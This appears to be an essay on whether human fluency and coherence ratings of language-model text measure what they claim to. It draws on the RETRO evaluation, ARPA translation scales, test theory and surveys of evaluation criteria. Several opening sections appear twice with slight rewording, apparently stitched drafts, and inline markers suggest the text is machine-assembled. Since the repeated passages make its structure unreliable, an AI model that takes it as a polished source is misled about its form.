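# Construct validity of fluency and coherence ratings in human evaluation of language models

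## How texts are rated for fluency and coherence, and what a valid rating would be

In human evaluation of language models, people read text that a model has written and judge its quality. Language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. A common evaluation method is the rating scale, a short ordered set of numbers, often 1 to 5. Raters (called "annotators" in many papers) give each text one number for a quality such as fluency, roughly how natural and well formed the language is, or coherence, roughly how well the text holds together. Researchers then average the numbers to compare models. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which such scores reflect the property that people take them to measure. An average coherence score may be very stable and still reflect a property other than coherence.

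### One rating, from the rater's seat

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model writes better if it can look things up. They compared their model, RETRO, which fetches related passages from a large text database as it writes, with an ordinary GPT-type model trained on the same text. For the human evaluation, the largest version of each model continued the same 200 prompts (openings of texts). Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated the 400 results, which had been shuffled. Twenty workers scored each text for fluency and another twenty for coherence, which gave 8,000 fluency ratings from 167 people and 8,000 coherence ratings from 210 people.

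Workers in the fluency task saw the prompt in black and the model's continuation in blue. They were told to rate only the continuation, to read for at least 20 seconds, and to ignore a final sentence cut off by the length limit. They then rated the continuation's fluency by choosing one of five buttons. A 5 ("Very Fluent") meant that the text looked human-written and had correct grammar. A 4 allowed a few minor grammar mistakes, a 3 ("Average") meant passable but less fluent than a 4, a 2 meant unclear passages and plain errors, and a 1 meant "Not Human-readable". Workers were also told that they might lose access to the task if their estimated accuracy fell too low, which presupposes that a fluency rating can be right or wrong.

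Separate workers rated coherence on a different scale, from "Not Relevant" to "Very Relevant", according to how much the continuation had to do with the prompt.

RETRO averaged 3.826 for fluency and 3.726 for coherence, compared with 3.818 and 3.715 for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues describe the two models as on par in one place and report a slight improvement in quality in another. The ratings support "on par", because the gaps are only 0.008 and 0.011 of a point. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a modest assumption on a five-point scale, then an average over 4,000 ratings has a standard error of about 0.016, and chance alone would typically put two equally good models about 0.02 apart.

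Sampling error is easier to deal with than the question of what the ratings measure. Someone who reads that the two models are on par in coherence will probably assume that their texts hang together equally well, but the raters judged whether a continuation was on the same topic as its prompt. A text can stay on topic and still contradict itself in every paragraph. It is also unclear what counted as fluent. Wang and colleagues print one continuation that raters marked low on fluency, a news item about a Quebec politician that ends in leftover web page text, including a link for reporting errors and boxes for a name and an email address. They attribute the low scores to improper formatting. The description of the five-point scale doesn't mention formatting, so each worker had to decide alone whether such text makes a continuation less fluent.

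### Where the scales come from

The design dates from the early 1990s, when the US defence research agency ARPA was funding several rival machine translation systems and needed to compare them. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the output on a metric modelled on the one the US government used for human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that the programme gave this up because it was hard to find enough experts in each language pair who could spare a week or more, and even harder to get a panel to reach a consensus.

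Literate English speakers who knew no foreign language replaced the panel and gave two ratings, adequacy and fluency. For adequacy, they scored how much of the information in a professional translation the machine's version contained. For fluency, they saw only the machine's version and judged whether each sentence read like good English. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, report that in the 1993 round, eleven raters scored fluency from one to five, where five meant a perfectly formed English sentence. For the 1994 round, the organisers kept the name and the scale but changed the task so that it also covered the influence of contextual meaning.

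In January 1994, thirty raters made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day. White and colleagues found significant effects of the rater, the text, the subject area and the text's position in the booklet, so the scores reflected more than translation quality. They controlled for these factors in the next round.

Many versions of the scale appeared. The Linguistic Data Consortium's version runs from "Flawless English" down to "Incomprehensible", with "Non-native English" in the middle, and its definition of fluency includes spelling and the customary use of names and titles. Researchers in natural language generation, who distrusted automatic formulas that score a text by its overlap with a reference text, also adopted ratings. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), rating scales and rankings had become their standard techniques by 2010.

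The method has lasted because it needs no experts or reference text, works on any kind of writing, and yields one number per system. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored the sentences of a new test set for fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether they sound natural to a native speaker, and the mean was 4.53. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), the instructions describe coherence as a consistent thread running through the text, as opposed to a jumble of topics, and fluency as grammatical English, with simple English counting as much as complex English. This definition of coherence concerns only the text itself, whereas the one in the RETRO study concerned the link between a text and its prompt.

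A construct is the property that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as coherence. A quality criterion is the aspect of the text that raters actually judge, and it is identified by that aspect, not just by its name. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of work from 2020 to 2025, instead collects criteria by name. An operationalisation is the concrete procedure that turns the construct into numbers. For coherence, RETRO had twenty Mechanical Turk workers rate each text on a five-point relevance scale and took a plain average of their ratings.

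### Random error, systematic error and agreement

Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when someone repeats the measurement, whatever it is that they measure. Validity concerns whether they measure the right thing. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carry over from educational testing the classical model that separates the two. It says that an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

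X = T + E

The error is independent of the true score and fluctuates around zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

We can't observe T, but we can still estimate reliability by putting the same texts through the same procedure twice, which gives X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with T, the covariance of the two sets of scores equals Var(T). Dividing it by Var(X) gives their correlation, which is therefore the reliability. Test-retest checks rely on this reasoning.

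Random error of this sort shrinks when ratings are averaged. If a single rater's error has a standard deviation of one point, the average of twenty independent raters has an error of about 0.22 points, and the average of eighty about 0.11. Systematic error shifts scores the same way every time. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a language exam whose marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge of some subject, so candidates without that knowledge lose marks at every sitting, however good their language is.

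Repeating the ratings does not remove a shift that recurs each time. If B is that shift, a rating is X = T + B + E. Two rounds of rating share T + B, so their correlation is Var(T + B) / Var(X), which can be close to 1 even when B accounts for most of the variance. Adding raters brings the average closer to T + B rather than to T.

If all raters score every text half a point too high, the gap between two models is unchanged. A shift that varies from text to text can distort the comparison. For example, if raters consistently mark down the web-page debris, a model that leaves more of it in its texts will score lower on fluency, however many raters there are. Whether the debris belongs in T or in B depends on what one means by fluency, and can't be determined from the scores alone.

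Evaluators usually check inter-rater agreement, which is only one part of reliability. It is how closely different raters' scores for the same texts match, usually after a correction for matches expected by chance (Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are two common coefficients). Uncorrected measures can overstate agreement. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* reports a mean fluency score of 4.53 and 97.7 per cent agreement, counting two raters as agreeing if their scores lie within one point of each other. The researchers chose this measure because it works better with skewed data. But with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.56, nearly all the scores must have been fours and fives, and two raters who tossed a coin to choose between four and five would agree 100 per cent of the time by this measure.

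Even agreement of a better kind is weak evidence of validity, because raters can all misread the concept in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this its central complaint. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several interviewees said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but their teams still pursued it because outsiders would not otherwise accept their data. None of the ten mentioned checking whether their labels could be told apart from labels for some other concept. Few papers report asking the same person to rate the same item again later. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive.

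They also distinguish five problems that can affect coherence ratings and look alike in a table of scores. Error means the worker made a mistake, for instance by skimming the text. Ambiguity means the instructions are unclear, for instance about whether staying on topic is enough. Impossibility means the text doesn't allow a judgment, as may happen when a continuation stops at the length limit before anyone can tell whether its argument is coherent. Subjectivity means raters' tastes differ, for instance over how much a writer may leave for the reader to work out. Identity means the wrong sort of rater did the work, such as a chatbot answering in a worker's place. More careful workers would fix the errors but not the unclear instructions.

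### What makes an interpretation of a score valid

The idea of construct validity comes from a committee of American psychologists drawing up standards for tests in the early 1950s. Later work builds on the account in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance, and holds that construct validity needs investigating whenever there is no external criterion that everyone accepts as an adequate definition of the quality being measured.

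In their invented example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and it has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim. These correlations would be expected if X measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

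A coherence score may track coherence, text length, grammar, or how well the raters know the subject, and a single average is not enough to tell which.

Defining coherence as the number these workers give on this form would make the score automatically valid, but it would give no grounds for generalising. Cronbach and Meehl do not object to a tester who only wants to predict one specific thing. Under this definition, however, Wang and colleagues learned only how a few hundred workers answered a relevance question about 400 texts in 2023. They use the ratings, along with several automatic measures, to support a claim about the writing itself, namely that retrieval improves text generation and is a promising direction for training future models.

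Human judgement need not remain the final standard. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were more regular and fitted a physical theory. Another measure of coherence might one day be trusted over human ratings in the same way, but that would require a theory of coherence good enough to justify overruling a reader.

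Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one. Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself, so the same rating form can support one conclusion but not another. Messick developed the theory for people's traits but explicitly extends it to scores for objects, including the quality of artistic products, so it can also apply to ratings of texts.

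Messick names two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow for its construct. The RETRO coherence score looks like a clear case, since it rates relevance to a prompt, which is at most one part of coherence. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also reflect something outside the construct. Low fluency marks for leftover web formatting may be an example, but Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. For instance, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of "mathematical power" is meant to measure.

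Three kinds of evidence come up most often when people argue about ratings. Applied to coherence they look like this:

- Content validity: the question and instructions cover what makes a text coherent, including links between sentences and freedom from contradiction, and do not stop at one part of it.
- Convergent validity: different ways of measuring coherence, such as two panels of raters or a rating and a count of contradictions, put the same texts at the top and the bottom.
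- Discriminant validity: coherence scores come apart from scores for other qualities, so that a text with clumsy grammar and a clear line of thought can score low on fluency and high on coherence.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate discriminant evidence with coherence and relevance, which they treat as distinct qualities but the RETRO study treated as one. They recommend testing for this evidence with a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between several qualities, each scored by several raters or methods.

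### From a broad concept to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) emphasise the work done before rating more than the tests run afterwards. Their framework, adapted from political science, has four levels. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. Systematisation narrows it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that also names the observable signs and how they combine. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, which includes guidelines, scales, choice of raters and rules for averaging. Applying the instrument to a set of texts produces the measurements. In the last process, interrogation, researchers work back from the measurements and the instrument to check whether they are valid.

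| Level | What it could be for coherence | In the study by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a text that hangs together | "Coherence" |
| Systematised concept | A definition, the signs that count for or against it, and a rule for combining them | Relevance of the continuation to its prompt |
| Instrument | Question, instructions, scale, raters, averaging | Five-point relevance scale, twenty workers per text, plain average |
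| Measurements | One score per text, then one per model | 3.726 and 3.715 |

A bare question such as "How coherent is this text, from 1 to 5?" goes straight from the top row to the third. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often make this jump. Their examples are two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. The crowd workers for these tests received only a loose definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation counts as one. When researchers skip the definition, each rater supplies their own, and it goes unrecorded.

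The RETRO study partly defined fluency and coherence. Its form defined fluency only through the rating scale, where the difference between a 4 and a 2 was mostly grammar. Its coherence task included a definition, but of a narrower concept than the word "coherence" in the summary suggests. In the framework of Wallach and colleagues, these faults are at different levels and need different repairs. Rewording the rating buttons might help with fluency. For coherence, it would be enough to report the result as relevance.

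There is a case for asking raters the question without elaboration. Wallach and colleagues report the most common argument, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them, and reply that this is no longer good enough once people deploy these systems widely. They also ask for stronger evidence behind high-stakes uses, so I think a loosely defined rating is probably good enough for a comparison of two research models that ends in a tie.

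## How texts are rated for fluency and coherence, and what a valid rating would be

In human evaluation of language models, people read what a model has written and judge its quality. Language models are programs that write by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. A common method is the rating scale, often numbered 1 to 5. Raters ("annotators" in many papers) pick one number per text for a quality such as fluency, roughly how natural and well formed the language is, or coherence, roughly how well the text holds together. Researchers then average the numbers and compare models. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which such scores reflect the property they are meant to measure. An average coherence score of 3.7 may be very consistent and still reflect a property other than coherence.

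### One rating, from the rater's seat

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model writes better if it can look things up. They compared RETRO, which retrieves related passages from a large text database as it writes, with a GPT-type model trained on the same text. For the human evaluation, the largest version of each model continued the same 200 prompts (openings of texts), and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the 400 results in shuffled order. Twenty workers scored each text for fluency and another twenty for coherence, giving 8,000 ratings per quality, from 167 people in the fluency task and 210 in the coherence task.

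Workers in the fluency task saw the prompt in black and the model's continuation in blue. They were told to rate only the continuation, to read for at least 20 seconds, and to ignore a last sentence cut off by the length limit. They then chose one of five buttons to rate how fluent the continuation was. A 5 ("Very Fluent") meant the text looked human-written and had correct grammar. A 4 allowed a few minor grammar mistakes, a 3 ("Average") meant the text was passable but less fluent, a 2 meant it had unclear passages and obvious errors, and a 1 meant it was "Not Human-readable". Workers were also told that they might lose access to the task if their estimated accuracy fell too low, which presupposes that a fluency rating can be right or wrong.

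Different workers rated coherence on a separate scale, from "Not Relevant" to "Very Relevant", according to how relevant the continuation was to the prompt.

RETRO averaged 3.826 for fluency and 3.726 for coherence, compared with 3.818 and 3.715 for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues call the two models on par in one place and report a slight improvement in quality in another. The gaps, 0.008 and 0.011 of a point, are small enough to support "on par". If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, which is a modest assumption on a five-point scale, an average over 4,000 ratings has a standard error of about 0.016, and two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance alone.

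Sampling error is easier to deal with than the question of what the ratings measure. Someone who reads that the two models are on par in coherence will probably assume that their texts hang together equally well, but the raters judged whether a continuation was about the same thing as its prompt. A text can stay on its subject throughout and still contradict itself in every paragraph. The fluency scores have a different problem. Wang and colleagues print one continuation that raters marked low, a news item about a Quebec politician that ends in leftover web page text, with a link for reporting errors and boxes for a name and an email address. They attribute the low scores to improper formatting. The description of the five-point scale doesn't mention formatting, so each worker had to decide alone whether such leftover text makes a continuation less fluent.

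### Where the scales come from

The design goes back to machine translation in the early 1990s, when the US defence research agency ARPA was funding several rival translation systems and needed a way to compare them. In 1992 panels of professional translators graded the output on a metric modelled on the one the US government used for human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that the programme gave this up because it was hard to find enough experts in each language pair who could spare a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree.

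Two ratings, adequacy and fluency, replaced the panel. The raters were literate English speakers who knew no foreign language. For adequacy, they scored how much of the information in a professional translation also appeared in the machine translation. For fluency, they saw only the machine translation and judged whether each sentence read like good English. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports that in the 1993 round eleven raters scored fluency from one to five, where five meant a perfectly formed English sentence. For the 1994 round, the organisers kept the name "fluency" but changed the task to include the influence of contextual meaning.

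The organisers knew that the scores reflected more than translation quality. In January 1994, thirty raters made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day. White and colleagues analysed the scores and found that the rater, the text, the subject area and the text's position in the booklet all had significant effects. They set out to control for these factors in the next round.

More versions of the scale followed. The one from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language data at the University of Pennsylvania, runs from "Flawless English" to "Incomprehensible", with "Non-native English" in the middle, and its definition of fluency includes spelling and the customary use of names and titles. Researchers in natural language generation, the study of programs that write, also adopted ratings. They distrusted the automatic formulas that score a text by its overlap with a reference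 text, and by 2010 rating scales and rankings had become their standard techniques, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026).

The method lasted because it needs no experts or reference text, works on any kind of writing, and yields one number per system. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored the sentences of a new test set from 1 to 5 for fluency, meaning whether they sound natural to a native speaker, and the mean was 4.53. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) instructed raters to treat coherence as a consistent thread running through the text, as opposed to a jumble of topics, and fluency as grammatical English, with simple English counting as much as complex English. This definition of coherence concerns how the parts of a text fit together, while the RETRO study's definition concerned the link between a text and its prompt.

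A construct is the property that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as coherence. A quality criterion is the aspect of the text that raters judge, and raters may judge different aspects under the same name. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of work from 2020 to 2025, collects criteria by name. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into numbers. RETRO's coherence score, for example, was the plain average of ratings that twenty Mechanical Turk workers gave each text on a five-point relevance scale.

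### Random error, systematic error and agreement

Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when someone repeats the measurement, whatever it is that they measure. Validity concerns whether they measure the right thing. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carry over from educational testing the classical model that separates the two. In it, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

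X = T + E

The error is independent of the true score and fluctuates around zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

We can't observe T directly, but we can still estimate reliability by putting the same texts through the same procedure twice, which gives X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors are independent of each other and of T, the covariance of the two sets of scores equals Var(T). Dividing this covariance by Var(X) gives the correlation between the two sets, which is therefore the reliability. Test-retest checks rely on this result.

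Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error. If a single rater's error has a standard deviation of one point, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points with twenty independent raters and about 0.11 with eighty. Systematic error is a shift that recurs with every measurement. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a language exam whose marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge, so candidates without it lose marks at every sitting, however good their language is.

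Repeating the ratings doesn't remove a shift B that recurs in every round. If X = T + B + E, two rounds share T + B, so their correlation is Var(T + B) / Var(X), which can be close to 1 even when most of it comes from B. Adding raters brings the average closer to T + B rather than to T.

When the aim is to compare two models, the shifts that matter are those that vary from text to text. If all raters are half a point too generous with every text, both models gain half a point and the gap between them is unchanged. But if raters consistently mark down the web-page debris, a model that leaves more of it behind will score lower on fluency, and adding raters will not remove the difference. Whether the debris belongs in T or in B depends on what one means by fluency, which cannot be determined from the scores.

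Evaluators usually check inter-rater agreement, which is narrower than reliability in general. It measures how closely different raters' scores for the same texts match, usually after a correction for matches expected by chance (Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are two common coefficients). Uncorrected measures can make agreement look better than it is. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* reports a mean fluency score of 4.53 with 97.7 per cent agreement, counting two raters as agreeing if their scores are within one point of each other. The researchers chose this measure because it handles skewed data better. But with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.56, nearly all the scores were probably fours and fives, and two people choosing between four and five at random would always agree by this measure.

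High agreement between raters, even after correction for chance, is weak evidence of validity, because raters can all misread the concept in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this its central criticism. It reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several interviewees acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correct labels, yet most teams kept pursuing it because outsiders would not otherwise accept their data. None of the ten mentioned checking whether their labels tracked some other concept instead. The paper also cites a count in which only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive report asking the same person to rate the same item again later.

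They also separate five problems that look alike in a table of scores, all of which can affect coherence ratings. Error occurs when, for example, a worker skims the text. Ambiguity comes from unclear instructions, which may not specify whether staying on topic is enough. Impossibility means the text can't be judged, as when a continuation stops at the length limit before anyone can tell whether its argument comes together. Subjectivity covers real differences of taste, for instance over how much a writer may leave for the reader to work out. Identity means that the wrong sort of rater did the work, such as a chatbot answering in a worker's place. Retraining the workers would reduce error but would not clarify the instructions.

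### What makes an interpretation of a score valid

The idea of construct validity comes from a committee of American psychologists who were drawing up standards for tests in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the account that later work builds on in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows in their test performance. They hold that construct validity needs investigating whenever investigators have no outside criterion that they accept as an adequate definition of the quality being tested.

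They give an invented example in which scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed to rule out rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim. This pattern is what we would expect if X measured anxiety, not ambition.

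A coherence score may reflect coherence, or it may reflect length, grammar, or the raters' familiarity with the subject. Readers cannot tell which from a single average.

One could avoid the problem by defining coherence as the number these workers give on this form, which would make the score automatically valid. Cronbach and Meehl do not object to a tester who only wants to predict one specific thing. But the definition gives no basis for generalising. Under it, Wang and colleagues learned only how 210 workers answered a relevance question about 400 texts. They use the ratings, along with several automatic measures, to support a broader claim about a property of the writing, namely that retrieval improves text generation and is a promising direction for training future models.

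Human judgement need not remain the final standard for coherence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were more regular and fitted a physical theory. A better instrument might one day replace ratings of coherence too, but somebody would first need a theory of coherence good enough to justify overruling readers.

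*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one. Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself, so the same rating form can support one conclusion but not another. Although the theory was made for people's traits, Messick explicitly extends it to scores for objects, including the quality of artistic products, so it can apply to texts too.

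Messick names two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow for its construct. The RETRO coherence score looks like a clear case, since relevance to a prompt is at most one part of coherence. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also reflect something outside the construct. Low fluency marks for leftover web formatting may be an example, but Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of "mathematical power" is meant to measure.

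Several kinds of evidence can count against these threats. Coherence ratings would have content validity if the question and instructions covered what makes a text coherent, including links between sentences and freedom from contradiction. They would have convergent validity if different ways of measuring coherence, such as two panels of raters, or a rating and a count of contradictions, ranked the same texts highest and lowest. They would have discriminant validity if coherence scores could differ from scores for other qualities, so that a text with clumsy grammar and a clear line of thought could score low on fluency and high on coherence. Xiao and colleagues explain discriminant evidence using coherence and relevance as two distinct qualities, which the RETRO study treated as one. They recommend testing for it with a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between scores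 for several qualities, each measured by several raters or methods.

### From a broad concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put more weight on the work done before texts are rated than on tests run afterwards. They adapt a framework from political science that has four levels. The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. Systematisation narrows it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that also names the observable signs and how they combine. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, which includes guidelines, scales, the choice of raters and rules for averaging. Applying the instrument to a set of texts produces the measurements. Interrogation is the further process of checking whether the instrument and its measurements are valid.

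| Level | What it could be for coherence | In the study by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a text that hangs together | "Coherence" |
| Systematised concept | A definition, the signs that count for or against it, and a rule for combining them | Relevance of the continuation to its prompt |
| Instrument | Question, instructions, scale, raters, averaging | Five-point relevance scale, twenty workers per text, plain average |
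| Measurements | One score per text, then one per model | 3.726 and 3.715 |

A question such as "How coherent is this text, from 1 to 5?", asked without a definition of coherence, goes straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often appear to do this. Their examples include two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, for which crowd workers received only a loose definition of a stereotype and had to rely on their own understanding, even to decide whether a true generalisation counts as one. When researchers don't define the concept, each rater has to define it for themselves, and those definitions are not recorded.

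The RETRO study only partly defined fluency and coherence for its raters. Workers had to infer what fluency meant from the rating scale, where the difference between a 4 and a 2 was mostly grammar. The coherence task included a definition, but it described a narrower concept than the word "coherence" in the summary. To fix the fluency rating, researchers would need to decide whether things like formatting count and then say so in the instructions. For coherence, it might be enough to report the result as relevance.

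There is a case for asking raters about fluency or coherence without defining the terms. Wallach and colleagues report the argument that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them, but reply that this is no longer good enough now that people rely on these systems in more real settings. They also accept that higher stakes call for stronger evidence, so a loose measure is probably adequate for a comparison of two research models that ends in a tie.

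A better defence of short definitions goes back to the ARPA programme. White and O'Connell wanted native speakers' intuitions, and a long definition may lead raters to follow rules instead. But this defence only works if the raters are judging roughly the same thing. That is plausible when they judge whether a single sentence reads like good English, and much less obvious when they judge whether a whole text is coherent. One way to find out is to ask raters what they took "coherent" to mean.

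## What published evaluations mean by fluency and coherence

Raters work from the question and instructions a researcher has written, so it helps to find out what researchers meant by "coherent" before asking what raters took it to mean. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) tried to find out what researchers meant by such terms across the field of natural language generation. They started from all 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the field's main conference and at the European workshop that merged with it in 2016. Of these, 165 reported a human evaluation. Papers often evaluated several qualities, and the survey counted each one separately, which gave 478 evaluations.

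### From 204 names to 71 criteria

Researchers use the word "fluency" for different things, so for each evaluation the surveyors recorded the name of the criterion, its definition and the question put to raters. They copied the paper's wording where it was given, and otherwise wrote their best guess at what the raters had judged. They then grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing and gave each group a standard name. If a paper reported "fluency" but its raters had answered a question about grammatical errors, the surveyors put the evaluation in the group for grammaticality. The papers used 204 names, and the surveyors identified 71 distinct criteria.

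The definition of the criterion was missing in 279 of the 478 evaluations (58 per cent), and the question put to raters was missing in 311 (65 per cent). In 98, the criterion had no name. Instructions to raters were almost never available. Even in the last round of work, a specialist needed 25 to 30 minutes to extract the evaluation details from one paper.

"Fluency" was among the most common names for evaluation criteria in the papers, but the survey sorted the evaluations with that name into 15 different groups. Evaluations named readability fell into 10 groups, coherence into 8 and naturalness into 6. The group that the survey called fluency, meaning that a text "flows well" and is not a string of unconnected parts, contains only 17 evaluations, while grammaticality contains 39.

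Seven of the 15 entries on the list for fluency are single criteria: fluency itself, grammaticality, readability, humanlikeness, and three versions of general quality. The other eight are combinations, such as grammaticality with readability, or coherence with humanlikeness and overall quality. Grammaticality appears in seven of the 15 entries, and fluency as the surveyors define it appears in three. The eight entries for coherence include good ordering of the content, correctness of the content, fit with the surrounding text, and the combination of fluency and grammaticality, which does not concern content.

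Some questions combine several criteria because researchers explain one quality in terms of others. A question meant to measure fluency, for example, may ask how grammatical and readable a text is. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty questions that mentioned two or more of their criteria, with an average of 2.48 and a maximum of four. If all fifty come from the 167 evaluations whose papers give the question, they make up 30 per cent of those evaluations. Raters answer such a question with a single number, so readers cannot tell how each rater weighed the criteria.

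### How much weight the count of fifteen can bear

The surveyors twice measured their agreement with one another, each time on ten papers from ACL, the main general conference in computational linguistics. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Their version gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. If one surveyor labels an evaluation "fluency" and a second labels the same evaluation "fluency" and "grammaticality", they share one label out of two and count as half in agreement.

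The surveyors agreed poorly on the standard criterion, the judgement on which the whole survey depends. In the second test, nine surveyors working alone reached an alpha of 0.12, and four pairs giving joint answers reached 0.19. The five individuals who agreed best with everyone else reached 0.25, but this figure is inflated because they were selected for their agreement. The same five reached 0.71 on what task a system performed and 0.64 on the type of rating instrument. The surveyors then improved their guidelines once more and coded all 165 papers, but did not test agreement on the final version.

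Nine specialists with written guidelines reached low agreement on what other specialists had measured. Howcroft and colleagues attribute this partly to papers that do not say clearly what they assessed. They also mention two causes in the survey itself. Surveyors found it hard to separate a criterion from the way of evaluating it, and some split a single name into several criteria where others did not.

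Noisy coding would produce many "meanings" even if there were only one. If thirty papers all meant the same thing by fluency, and the surveyors picked the intended label half the time and otherwise chose at random among ten neighbouring labels, they would find about nine meanings on average, eight of them spurious. These numbers are invented, but an alpha of 0.12 to 0.25 doesn't suggest that the real coding was much more accurate. Common names would also seem more ambiguous than rare ones, because coders would have more chances to disagree about them. Howcroft and colleagues answer that clarity is frequent too and has only four meanings, but they cite the frequency of their own standard label, which doesn't show how many papers used the word.

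Some of the fifteen entries also differ only in how much a paper disclosed. The standard criteria form a hierarchy, with fluency as a special case of "goodness" of a text in its own right. A vague definition of fluency therefore gets the general label, even if the researcher meant the same thing as one who defined it fully and got the specific label. The printed list contains one combination twice, so the count may be fourteen.

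The low agreement therefore weakens the claim that papers using the word "fluency" fall into fifteen groups, each with its own understanding of it. It weakens the counts of missing definitions and questions much less, because those counts require little interpretation. It even lends some support to the more modest claim that readers can't tell from published papers what raters judged. Raters may still have received excellent instructions when a paper's description is unhelpful, so showing that researchers mean different things requires looking at definitions they wrote down.

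Sorting criteria by name alone gives better figures. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a language model sorted the names into a later version of the same scheme, and two people rated 155 of its choices from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.45 and 4.81. It is easy to match the word "fluency" to a category named Fluency. The difficulty is in working out from the paper what the raters had to do.

### Three definitions of fluency, and some newer ones

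*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three evaluations from 2020 that report fluency scores. Yu and colleagues, who generated questions, describe the task only as "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys, who generated poems, asked whether a poem was "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". Pan and colleagues, who also generated questions, asked whether a question "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

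These definitions would rank the same questions differently. "Of which country is it the case that Paris is its capital?" is awkward but grammatical and makes sense, so it should score well under the second and third definitions and badly with a rater who judges how the sentence flows. "How many corners does a Tuesday have?" is smooth and grammatical but illogical. A system that produced many questions like the one about Tuesday would look fluent in one evaluation and poor in another for the same output.

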